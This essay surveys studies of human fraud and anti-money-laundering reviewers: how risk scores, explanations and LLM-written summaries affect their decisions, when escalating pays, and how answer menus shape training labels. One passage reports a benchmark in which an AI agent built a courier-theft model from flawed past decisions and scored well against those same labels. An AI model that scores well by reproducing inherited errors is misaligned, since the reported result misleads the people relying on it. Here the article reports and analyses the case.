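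| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Seconds per order | Frauds caught, of 150 | Legitimate orders refused, of 850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 73 | 159 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 74 | 102 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 58 | 90 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 61 | 103 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 58 | 68 |
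| Data, score and random facts | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 58 | 85 |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 45 | 81 |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points. For every 1,000 orders reviewed, analysts with the score on the screen refused 57 fewer legitimate ones and caught one more fraud. Since a missed fraud costs the merchant almost four times as much as a wrong refusal, the financial gain was small. Regret fell by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers recalculated regret with many other cost assumptions, counting a missed fraud at one to six times the order's value, and found no significant difference between conditions under any of them.

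Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here. Approving every order unread would have been 85% accurate, with an estimated regret of 13%. The analysts had both lower accuracy and lower regret than this in every condition. They were most accurate in the LIME condition, but their regret was also highest there, although that difference was not significant either.

Escalated orders affect some of these figures, because each one counts as a correct decision and adds 600 seconds. The frauds caught therefore probably include some that the analysts escalated rather than declined. With the data alone, analysts declined about 224 orders in 1,000. If 159 of those were legitimate, about 65 were fraudulent, and escalation would account for the other eight or so of the 73 frauds caught. For the score, the same subtraction gives 68 frauds declined and about six escalated. The comparison between the two conditions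 hardly changes.

Most of the time that the score appeared to save came from fewer escalations, each of which carried a 600-second penalty. Analysts escalated 59 orders in 1,000 with the data alone and 22 with the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. Without the penalty, the average decision took roughly 44 seconds with the data alone and 38 with the score. A merchant that pays senior analysts does benefit from sending them fewer orders, but the score did little to speed up reading.

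### Explanations and confidence

In the second experiment, explanations slowed the analysts down without measurably improving their decisions. Compared with showing the score alone, SHAP added 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter added 14. Escalation accounts for only about six of the extra seconds for SHAP and four for TreeInterpreter. LIME added six seconds, but the difference was not significant.

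The random and irrelevant explanations produced about the same regret as the real ones. The results may not have been equal in every respect, since analysts caught only 45 of 150 frauds with the irrelevant explanations, the fewest in any condition. But one odd figure is not very surprising with seven conditions and only about 75 frauds in each. It is safer to conclude that the real explanations gave analysts no detectable advantage over the random and irrelevant ones.

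The analysts noticed the nonsense. They rated the quality of the information on the screen much lower, even lower than when they had seen only the data, although the same data and score were still there. Yet they did not escalate more orders or decide very differently.

The analysts' confidence rose with the real explanations. After each decision, they rated how sure they were on a scale of one to five. They gave the top rating to 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which also had the highest regret. They rated the quality of the information highest with LIME too, although they had liked it least in the first experiment. An employer who chose an explanation tool by asking reviewers how confident it made them would have learned nothing about the quality of their decisions, and would have chosen a different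 tool depending on the year.

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts said they had used the explanations differently. One used them to find parts of the data worth a second look. Another stopped reading them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each explanation and checked it against the data, which may be more than analysts would do on a working day. The analysts wanted to know how often such explanations had been right before and whether the reasons matched their own team's practice. One also wanted the main points in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

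### Why the two experiments disagree

Seeing the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost six in the second. The share of fraud also differed, at about half in the first and 15% in the second, but this difference does not explain the reversal by itself. If the analysts' error rates on fraudulent and legitimate cases in the second experiment are applied to a sample that is half fraud, seeing the score still raises accuracy, from 65.0% to 68.7%. If the rates from the first are applied to a sample with 15% fraud, seeing the score still lowers accuracy, from 77.0% to 72.1%. Either the analysts behaved differently in the two experiments, or the results are partly due to chance.

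Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic share of fraud could change analysts' behaviour. Analysts who expect mostly genuine orders may do badly when half are fraudulent. That seems likely, and it fits the low share of frauds they caught in the first experiment, but it would hurt them with or without the score. The high share of fraud may have made the scores misleading. Every score in both experiments lay between 500 and 617, and in ordinary work an order with a middling score is usually genuine. An analyst who relied on that experience would be reassured too often in a sample with so much fraud. Nobody has tested this explanation.

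The option to escalate doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers counted escalated orders as correct, and the analysts escalated more when they had only the data, so this rule favored the data-only condition over the one with the score.

Luck may have played a large part. The first experiment had 200 orders in each of the two conditions and a borderline result, while the second had 500 and a p-value of 0.03. The second deserves more weight because it also had the more realistic task and a measure closer to what the merchant cares about. It still does not show whether the score reduces the merchant's losses or makes no difference to them. One very expensive fraud can change regret substantially, and the researchers did not work out how large a change in regret their sample could have detected.

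A weakness of both experiments is that the analysts always worked with the data alone first, then with the score, and then with explanations. Practice could therefore make the later screens look better than they are, and boredom could make them look worse. In the second experiment, SHAP came first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant facts came last. The researchers suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then. Separating the effect of the screen from the effect of practice would require shuffling the order of the conditions.

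The study also had only three analysts, because no others were available for the job. Statistical adjustments for differences between the three left the main results unchanged, but 500 decisions by three people are much weaker evidence about analysts in general than one decision each by 500 people. The analysts received no feedback during the second experiment, and might have learned to use explanations better if they had.

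The restriction to the review band matters most for oversight because the analysts never had to judge a genuine order with a score of 950 or a fraud with a score of 50. Neither experiment compared their decisions on orders where the score was wrong with those where it was right, so the experiments cannot show how often an extreme but wrong score misleads a professional fraud analyst.

### A risk score at a European bank

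Bank investigators have described how a risk score can sway them. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) draws on 23 interviews at a European bank between August 2020 and August 2021, with people including investigators, the senior staff who plan their work, and the developers of a new model for money-laundering alerts. The bank already had 70 to 100 fixed rules that raised alerts, and the new model scored some of these alerts from 1 to 100.

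The bank tried two ways of using the score. In the first, software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut the investigators' workload by about a fifth, and a separate team checked the closures. The investigators never saw the score. In the second, every alert stayed open, and investigators saw whether the model rated it a low, medium or high priority.

One investigator said that they never looked closely at the numbers, but that knowing the priority "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". A colleague thought knowing the priority might help some people decide but might also create "a mental bias". Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators could put little effort into alerts with low scores and a lot into those with high ones. Alerts that the model wrongly scored low would then get too little effort.

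Staff also disliked having a score with no explanation. One planner did not know what a low score meant, and worried that investigators would waste time trying to work out why the model had given a high one. The developers could supply technical measures of the model's performance, but doubted that investigators would find them informative. Investigators talked about where the customer lives, which shops they use, and what is normal for them, and the model did not have all of that information.

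Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank should either hide the score from investigators or add an explanation in terms they use. The planners wanted to keep seeing the score because they used it to send the most suspicious alerts out first. Hiding it only from investigators would be a reasonable compromise, although investigators who know this order could still guess the score from an alert's place in the queue.

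The interviews record what staff said about the score's influence, and people are not always good judges of what influences them. The researchers did not compare decisions made with and without the score. The interviews also come from money-laundering work, where an investigation takes much longer than a minute, so a score has more chance to affect how much work the investigator does before deciding. They are good evidence that staff noticed the problem, but not of how large it was.

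### "Look here" against "do this"

A machine can draw attention to a decision without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with direct recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, a chess program showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but gave no move. The players also played some games without help.

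Players chose better moves at the marked moments when they were given either a recommended move or a "look here" signal, and the recommended move helped more. On the moves that followed, players made more mistakes and took longer if they had been given a recommended move, but played better if they had been given a "look here" signal. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the "look here" signal alone, while weaker players gained less from it and often needed more explicit help.

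A plain fraud flag resembles the "look here" signal, and a screen that recommends refusal resembles the suggested move. If the comparison holds, experienced reviewers might do nearly as well with a screen that only marked what was unusual about an order and left the decision to them, though new reviewers might need more guidance.

The comparison with chess is limited because orders in a fraud queue are usually unrelated, while a chess player who copies a move without understanding it has to continue from the resulting position. A long investigation is probably closer to a chess game, since early findings determine what the investigator looks for next.

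The chess program was also almost always right, both about the moves and about which moments mattered. Most fraud flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong behind 85 of every 100 flags has less reason to stop and think than a player who learns that every signal marks a real turning point. The experiment is good evidence that correct advice can have a downside, but it did not test what players do with bad advice.

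### Case summaries written by AI

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 give reviewers a written summary instead of a list of facts and numbers. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes the summary from the case data or the reasons for the score.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC uses such a system to find money mules, customers whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each week a statistical model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. For each case they will review, SHAP picks out the ten facts that most influenced the score. A language model then turns those facts into a short account of the warning signs, with reasons and references to the data.

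In a month of use, three full-time analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 a month to about 269. This is a large improvement, but it compares two ways of choosing alerts, and a model that picks better cases would raise the share confirmed even if the analysts saw no summaries.

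The yield has another weakness as a measure of the summaries. An alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst may have read the summary first. If well-written summaries persuaded analysts to confirm alerts about some innocent customers, the yield would go up.

That possibility deserves attention because the language model is asked for suspicious patterns that explain the case's current risk score, but not for innocent explanations or facts that count against suspicion. One published summary mentions that the customer had "been around" for over 32 years, and suggests that someone might be using established accounts for illicit purposes. A reviewer might well have found that history reassuring. The analyst confirmed this case as a mule, so the suspicion was apparently right, but the same sentence could appear in the summary of an innocent customer.

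Zhang and colleagues had independent evaluators rate three language models' summaries of 20 cases. The evaluators did not know which model had written each summary. The model that the bank chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. The three models' errors included misreading ratios of money in to money out and exaggerating a fact's influence on the fraud score, occasionally tenfold. All 20 cases involved confirmed mules, so the evaluation did not test how the models describe innocent customers, whom a list of warning signs harms most.

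The analysts said that the summaries reduced their mental effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. An earlier version had shown them bar charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. They also said the summaries drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. This feedback from people who do the work is useful, but it does not include timings or comparisons of decisions. The merchant's analysts had also rated explanations highly, even though those explanations had slowed them down.

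Another system's claim to save time has even weaker evidence behind it. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that drafts suspicious activity reports, the documents in which financial firms tell the authorities about possible crime. It reports time savings of about 61%. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the efficiency gains at an average of 3.06 out of 5, and the researchers converted that rating to a percentage by dividing it by five. The percentage doesn't measure time saved, because a score of 3, the middle of the scale, would become 60% whether a draft saved the investigator two minutes or two hours.

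The same investigators gave the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness. Naik and colleagues had first tried giving the case data directly to general-purpose language models. On complicated cases, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Investigators took so long to check and correct those drafts that they saved no time. The final system adds separate steps to check the text and leaves the last review to an investigator.

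*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) takes automation further, with software that plans an investigation of a card payment, writes its own programs to search the transaction records, draws charts and interprets them. The software then produces a full report of every step and a shorter version with the evidence it rates as most important. The analyst sees the shorter version. On two public datasets, a language model that read only these reports classified payments almost perfectly, and another language model judged the quality of the evidence. These tests show that the reports contained enough information for a machine to decide correctly, but not whether a person would notice if the software had left out something important.

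A fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 difficult cases from simulated mobile-money data, half of them fraudulent. The model could look up the transaction, the fraud score with its reasons, the accounts' connections and some similar past cases before giving a verdict and a written rationale. It was right in 39 cases, while a simple rule that treated any score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43.

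The language model departed from that rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them. Each time, the rule had indicated fraud and the language model classified the payment as legitimate, largely because it looked more like a legitimate past case than a fraudulent one. Eight cases are too few to prove that the language model was worse than the rule, but they show why a reviewer should not judge a verdict by how well it reads. In one case, the language model wrote that the fraud score was the strongest evidence and that payments from nine different senders could be suspicious, but it still cleared the payment, which was fraudulent.

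A better format could make such errors easier to find. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) require the language model to cite a specific piece of evidence for each main claim and list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence. They also change a fact in the case, for instance by removing a link to a risky account, and check whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations but 0.88 for evidence that supported the claims, so a reviewer who checks only that a cited record exists would miss some errors.

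None of these studies gave reviewers a wrong summary to see whether they would catch it. Sharma's six mistakes would suit such a test, since each was a fraud that came with a coherent rationale for releasing the payment. Researchers could give one group of analysts the case files alone and another group the same files with the rationales, then count how many fraudulent payments each group released.

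## The answers the reviewer can give

Suppose a reviewer has read all the information on screen about the headphones order and thinks there is a 30% chance of fraud. If the only buttons are "approve" and "refuse", the reviewer should refuse, since 30% is above the merchant's break-even point of about 21%. A reviewer who is certain of fraud will press the same button, so anyone reading the record later can't tell the two refusals apart.

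The available answers therefore limit which doubts a reviewer can express. They also affect how much work it takes to disagree with the machine, and what a model will learn if the company retrains it on the reviewers' decisions.

### From two answers to three

In the first experiment with the merchant's analysts, the only options were to accept or decline an order. Two options are quick to use and easy to count, but analysts have to use the same click to act on the order and to give their opinion of it. The payment company Stripe separates the two by letting a merchant's reviewer approve a completed payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud, according to its *Review payments*. A reviewer who puts the risk of fraud at 30% can refund the money without reporting a payment that is probably genuine. The merchant can also refund a payment after approving it, but cannot undo a refund.

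None of these answers lets the reviewer pass the case to someone else. Oracle's *Alerts Decision* describes a menu with that option, though the software checks payments for suspicious matches rather than scoring them for fraud. An analyst can block a payment, release it or escalate it to a supervisor. If the bank requires two people to agree, the first two answers become "recommend to block" and "recommend to release". The supervisor then makes the final decision or rejects the alert, sending it back to the analyst.

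Analysts can involve a supervisor by recommending a decision or by escalating an alert they are unsure about. A supervisor who opens an alert marked "block recommended" already knows the analyst's opinion, so the supervisor's agreement is a weaker check. Oracle's software treats every released alert as a false positive, so a hesitant release looks the same as a certain one unless the analyst mentions the doubt in the required comment.

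People who review other kinds of work often want an option between yes and no. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of programmers who check each other's code, asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. For code written by a person, 44.7% said they would ask for specific evidence before approving, 19.8% would approve it and record the doubt, and 19.4% would block it until someone resolved the question. Nearly two thirds therefore said they would choose an option that an approve-or-block menu leaves out. These are programmers' accounts of their own habits, and they may not carry over to fraud review because a code change can usually wait longer than a payment.

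### When escalation is worth its cost

The cost estimates behind Percent Dollar Regret can show when a third answer pays. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance of fraud after reading the case, v the value of the order, and c the cost of a senior analyst's time. The expected costs are:

- approve: 3pv
- refuse: 0.8(1 − p)v
- escalate: c, if the senior analyst is always right

Escalation is cheapest when c is lower than both of the other costs, which means that

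c / (3v) < p < 1 − c / (0.8v)

Suppose the senior analyst's ten minutes cost $10. Escalation is then best for a $100 order when p is between about 3% and 87%, but it is never best for a $15 order. The choice between approving and refusing is hardest at p = 21%, where both cost about 0.63 times the order's value. For a $15 order that is $9.47, less than the $10 cost of escalating. The smallest order worth escalating is about $16.

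The range for a $100 order is wide. At the review band's average fraud rate of 15%, escalation would be cheaper than approval for any order above about $22, yet the merchant's analysts escalated only a few orders in a hundred. After reading an order, an analyst may put the chance of fraud close to zero, which would make approval the better choice. Escalation can also cost well over the senior analysts' wages, because time they spend on one case is unavailable for others.

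When senior staff have limited time, the reviewer should escalate the cases with the largest expected saving, which are not always the most doubtful ones. This rule comes from *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which uses environmental data. For a $1,000 order with a 5% chance of fraud, approval would cost $150 on average, so a $10 escalation saves $140. For a $100 order with a 21% chance, escalation saves about $53. The larger order should go first, even though the reviewer is fairly confident that it is genuine.

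The calculation so far assumes that the senior analyst never makes a mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues made the same assumption in their experiment, although the analysts had told them only that a correct answer was very likely. The deferral paper's formula drops it by adding the expected cost of the second reviewer's errors. If the senior analyst is right with probability a, whether or not the order is fraudulent, then

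cost of escalating = c + (1 − a) × (3pv + 0.8(1 − p)v)

The table applies this formula with the cost of escalation still at $10.

| How often the senior analyst is right | Escalate a $100 order when p is between | Smallest order ever worth escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% and 87.5% | $16 |
| 90% | 6.5% and 60.8% | $20 |
| 80% | 10.2% and 43.5% | $26 |
| 70% | 14.5% and 31.5% | $40 |

The upper limit falls quickly because, when fraud is likely, a senior analyst's mistake is usually to miss a fraud, which is the more expensive error. The first row may be roughly accurate for stolen cards, but the lower rows are probably more realistic for bank transfers that a deceived customer may confirm.

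### Fewer escalations when the score is visible

In the second experiment, the merchant's analysts escalated 5.9% of orders when they had only the data and 2.2% when they could also see the fraud score. That is about 30 orders out of 500 compared with 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

This change accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save, because the published averages include the 600-second penalty for each escalation. With a 30-minute penalty, the longest the researchers considered, the apparent saving would be about 72 seconds.

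The assumption that senior analysts are always right has much less effect on the accuracy results, because the analysts escalated few orders. If the senior analysts were wrong about one escalated order in ten, accuracy would fall from 76.6% to 76.0% with the data alone and from 82.2% to 82.0% with the score.

It is harder to say whether the analysts escalated less because the score gave them good reason to be confident or because it made them overconfident. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published rates, of what happened to each kind of order per 1,000 orders.

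| Outcome | Data alone | Data and score |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, approved | 640 | 732 |
| Legitimate, escalated | 51 | 16 |
| Legitimate, refused | 159 | 102 |
| Fraudulent, approved | 77 | 76 |
| Fraudulent, escalated | 8 | 6 |
| Fraudulent, refused | 65 | 68 |

Nearly all of the difference in escalations came from legitimate orders. When analysts could see the score, they approved more of these orders without letting more fraud through, so their extra confidence looks mostly justified. But the evidence on fraud is limited, because the escalated frauds in the table represent only about four actual orders in one condition and three in the other.

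In the same experiment, however, the analysts escalated even fewer orders when the screen added the random facts (1.2%) or the irrelevant ones (1.6%), though neither gave them reason to be more certain. The order of the conditions may explain this. Still, the analysts caught the fewest frauds with the irrelevant facts, and a manager who saw only the low escalation rate might have mistaken it for skill.

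Experiments with the general public show that AI advice can make people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In another, with no money at stake, AI advice raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

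Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and taking 10 cents for a wrong one helped only a little. When the advice appeared automatically, as a fraud score does, people declined to answer 1% of the time without these incentives and 7% with them. People who had no advice declined 35% and 39% of the time, respectively. A fraud score is more reliable than the advice in this study, and a professional analyst has evidence to check it against, so the effect in fraud review may be much smaller. But Marcoccia and colleagues show that people can stop saying "I don't know" while becoming less accurate.

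To tell whether fewer escalations reflect justified confidence or a loss of warranted doubt, a company would need to compare how often reviewers escalate cases where the score was right and cases where it was wrong. If escalations fell only where the score was right, the drop would be an improvement.

### Longer menus and what the model learns

SAS's *Prescribed Environment for Payments* (2020), a set of recommended settings for banks that use the company's fraud software, gives reviewers nine answers. Four of them are conclusions about the case:

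- *Assumed genuine*: the reviewer has enough information to think the activity is legitimate but has not confirmed this with the customer.
- *Verified activity*: the customer has confirmed that the activity is legitimate.
- *Assumed fraud*: the reviewer has enough information to think the activity is fraudulent but has not confirmed this with the customer.
- *Confirmed fraud*: the customer has confirmed that the activity was unauthorised.

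A fifth answer, *reroute*, sends the alert to a queue for special handling, such as one for important clients. The remaining four (*skip*, *reschedule*, *save pending* and *save pending with block*) leave the case undecided for now.

The difference between "assumed" and "confirmed" may not affect today's payment, but it matters a great deal if the bank later retrains its model on the records. The model learns from past cases labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, so if a label comes only from a reviewer's assumption, the model learns to reproduce the reviewer's judgments, including the mistakes.

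With the score visible, the merchant's analysts refused about 170 of every 1,000 orders, and 102 of those were legitimate. If the merchant recorded every refusal as fraud, 60% of the fraud labels from these orders would be wrong. A model retrained on those labels could give higher scores to customers like those wrongly refused, and reviewers who trusted the scores might then refuse more of them.

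Chargebacks would later expose many of the about 76 frauds that the analysts approved, but not the wrong refusals. A wrong label of "assumed fraud" may therefore stay in the records permanently unless somebody contacts the customer. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, it can also take six months or more to confirm a possible problem after noticing it, and a company that retrains sooner has to rely partly on assumptions.

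The absence of a fraud label is also weak evidence that a case is legitimate. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats confirmed fraud as reliable and everything else as unknown. If p is the true chance of fraud and η the share of frauds that nobody records, then

chance that the records show fraud = (1 − η) × p

If 30% of frauds go unrecorded, a group with a true fraud rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 7%. This calculation holds only if every fraud is equally likely to go unrecorded. The cleverest frauds are probably missed most often, so the records would understate the risk most for the cases where reviewers need the most help.

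*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated business data, includes a case of misleading labels. Of the 659 couriers a delivery company's software had warned about possible theft, 203 were deactivated, and 199 of those were thieves. But 254 of the 456 who kept their accounts were thieves too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the company's past decisions as labels and built a model that scored 0.932 out of 1 at ranking couriers, measured against those same labels. The instructions had recommended the labels, so the result isn't a fair test of the AI's own judgement, but it shows how a model can score well by reproducing an old system's mistakes.

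Money-laundering records have similar problems. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that a bank's report to the authorities does not prove a crime took place, and an investigator may wrongly close a case that did involve a crime.

In some systems, a reviewer's answer also affects the customer's later payments. According to Ravelin's *Payment Fraud Integration*, if a reviewer marks a customer as genuine, the company's fraud software will always recommend allowing that customer. If "genuine" is the only favourable answer, a reviewer who is 80% sure gives the same lasting approval as one who has spoken to the customer. A menu with an "assumed genuine" option would let reviewers approve today's payment and still have later ones checked.

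Training only on confirmed cases would avoid many wrong labels but create a different bias, because it would leave out customers who don't answer the phone. Some confirmations are also wrong because the customer has been deceived. A reasonable compromise is to keep confirmed and assumed cases separate, give the assumed ones less weight in training, and use random audits to find out how often the assumptions are right.

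Longer menus have drawbacks too. Reviewers have to learn the differences between the answers and apply them consistently under time pressure. Some answers take far more work than others. "Assumed genuine" takes a click, while "verified activity" requires reaching the customer. A reviewer with a long queue may choose "assumed genuine" even when a call is needed, or choose "verified activity" without calling. A bank could check for missing calls by comparing the "verified activity" answers with its phone records.

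Even a long list of answers can leave out a common one. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff asked what made it difficult for the person to find work and chose from 22 fixed answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the list did not include homelessness or a criminal record, though both came up repeatedly. For a homeless person, one member of staff sometimes chose "too much competition", since employers did not want people without an address. The record would have looked complete to anyone who later analysed the data, although the reason was false.

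### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Many screens let a reviewer accept the machine's opinion with one click but require an explanation or a correction from a reviewer who disagrees. This can add a lot of work in a fraud queue where most flags are false alarms. If a reviewer at the merchant had to spend one minute explaining each decision to clear a flagged order, the explanations for all 850 legitimate orders in every 1,000 would take about 14 hours. If the merchant required explanations only for refusals, explaining the refusal of all 150 frauds would take two and a half hours.

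Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of imbalance in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly extracted by AI, and the worker had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They varied three conditions independently, which produced eight groups:

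- Half the workers who marked a figure as incorrect had to supply the right one, while the others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Workers who had to supply the correct figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. As expected, they missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, but the difference was not significant in a statistical model that controlled for the other conditions and the workers' characteristics.

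The extra work made people more willing to agree, but it didn't make them less accurate overall because the two kinds of error happened to balance in this task. It could still do harm elsewhere, where one kind of error may be much worse than the other. If reviewers have to do extra work to overrule a fraud system, greater willingness to agree means they refuse more genuine customers when the system recommends refusal and let through more fraud when it recommends approval.

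The first three figures and the bonus had no clear effect, but workers who were sceptical about AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Workers caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the cases that the first group rejects, so that nobody can avoid work by agreeing. A fraud team could do something similar by letting the reviewer clear a flag with one click and giving any further paperwork to somebody else.

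In Polish job centres, changing the group that the software chose for an unemployed person took staff more effort than accepting it. They had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that staff changed only 0.58% of classifications, although 49.3% of staff had used the option at least once. They attribute this partly to the written justification, which took time and could be inspected by the ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014, each staff member was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

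These causes came together, so the 0.58% can't show how much the justification alone mattered. A low rate of changes also doesn't prove that staff accepted many wrong classifications. It probably understates how often they disagreed, because they also had some control over the answers the software used. One interviewee described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the automatic score. If disagreeing openly takes too much work, staff may change the inputs instead, and the records will then show agreement. After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system, the government planned to abolish it by December 2019.

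Designers may deliberately make one answer take more effort than another. If a user of Oracle's software tries to release an alert with a match marked as suspicious, a window appears, and Oracle tells the user to block or escalate the alert instead. A bank may reasonably want that extra step when a wrong release could have serious consequences. It should then expect some extra wrong blocks, and measure both kinds of error.

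### Preselected answers and required reasons

A preselected answer makes agreement even easier, because the reviewer only has to leave it unchanged. If a screen opens with "refuse" already selected, an auditor cannot tell from a recorded refusal whether the reviewer agreed with it or just moved on. If no option is preselected, the reviewer has to click once more, but the record is clearer.

The available evidence on preselection comes from writing with AI rather than fraud review. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study based partly on interviews, an AI system put its suggestions directly into people's text. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default", and some participants didn't notice that keeping a suggestion was a choice. The interviews help explain how a default might influence people, but they don't measure the effect.

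*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) compared different ways of accepting AI suggestions in a university course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from an AI model. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Of the students who could accept everything at once, 32.3% did. Of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 30.8% still accepted all eight. Requiring separate decisions seems to have made little difference to how many students accepted everything.

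A third group had to give a written reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion. Only 15.6% of these students accepted everything. The main comparison covered 129 students who decided on each suggestion, either with or without giving reasons. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be chance. The requirement therefore made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than more reluctant to accept suggestions in general.

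Unlike the rules in the Polish job centres, this requirement applied to both answers, so students could not avoid writing by agreeing. That may be why it worked better, although the tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison. It also raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept every suggestion. That is about 22 extra seconds per suggestion, which would be a large addition to a fraud review that takes 40 seconds.

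Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Those rejections were correct, but Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the students had noticed the flaws. Fraud reviewers could also give shallow reasons, especially when the software supplies the wording. Oracle's software offers standard comments for alerts, and SAS provides ready-made notes, including one stating that the customer has confirmed the activity as genuine. Such notes save typing and make records consistent, but a bank would learn more about why a reviewer disagreed with a flag from a short note naming the fact that changed the reviewer's mind, such as an earlier order to the same address.

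## Snoozing, holding and other ways to postpone a decision

A reviewer who can't settle a case may be able to defer it, which means leaving it undecided for now. A hold keeps the money from moving in the meantime. A snooze silences an alert, or one type of alert for one customer, until a set time or until a set condition is met. Escalation also leaves a case open but assigns it to a named person or team, whereas a deferred case may have no owner until something brings it back for review.

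### What "later" does to the money

Suppose the reviewer of the headphones order clicks "later" at two in the afternoon. If the shop holds the parcel until somebody decides, a genuine customer gets it late and a thief gets nothing. If the warehouse ships every order at four unless someone has refused it, clicking "later" has the same effect as approving the order, except that someone still has two hours to refuse it. And if the button also stops the system from raising this kind of alert about this customer for a month, the reviewer has also made a decision about orders the customer hasn't placed yet.

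| What the button does | Who bears the risk meanwhile | What can bring the case back | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpones the decision and holds the money | A genuine customer, whose payment or goods arrive late | A set date, the customer's reply or a legal deadline | The system's default applies, which may be to release or to refuse |
| Postpones the decision and lets the money move | Whoever would pay for the fraud | The same events, if they come before the money is out of reach | The payment goes through |
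| Silences future alerts | Whoever would pay for a later fraud | An end date, a spending limit or a stronger warning sign | Later payments skip that check |

Four of the answers in SAS's recommended settings leave a case undecided. An analyst who chooses *reschedule* sets a date and time for the alert to return, and can also block the payment or the account if the risk looks high. *Save pending* is for an analyst who can't tell whether the activity is risky and doesn't want to apply or remove a block. *Save pending with block* is for one who has enough doubt to block the activity but not enough information to assume fraud. *Skip* is listed in the same group without a definition, so a bank that uses it should write one.

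*Save pending* is the easiest of these to misread. It neither adds nor removes a block, so its effect depends on what happened before the analyst opened the alert. A payment that a rule has already stopped stays stopped, but any other payment can go through while the case is pending. A manager therefore can't tell how much money is at risk from the number of pending cases without also checking which of them have a block.

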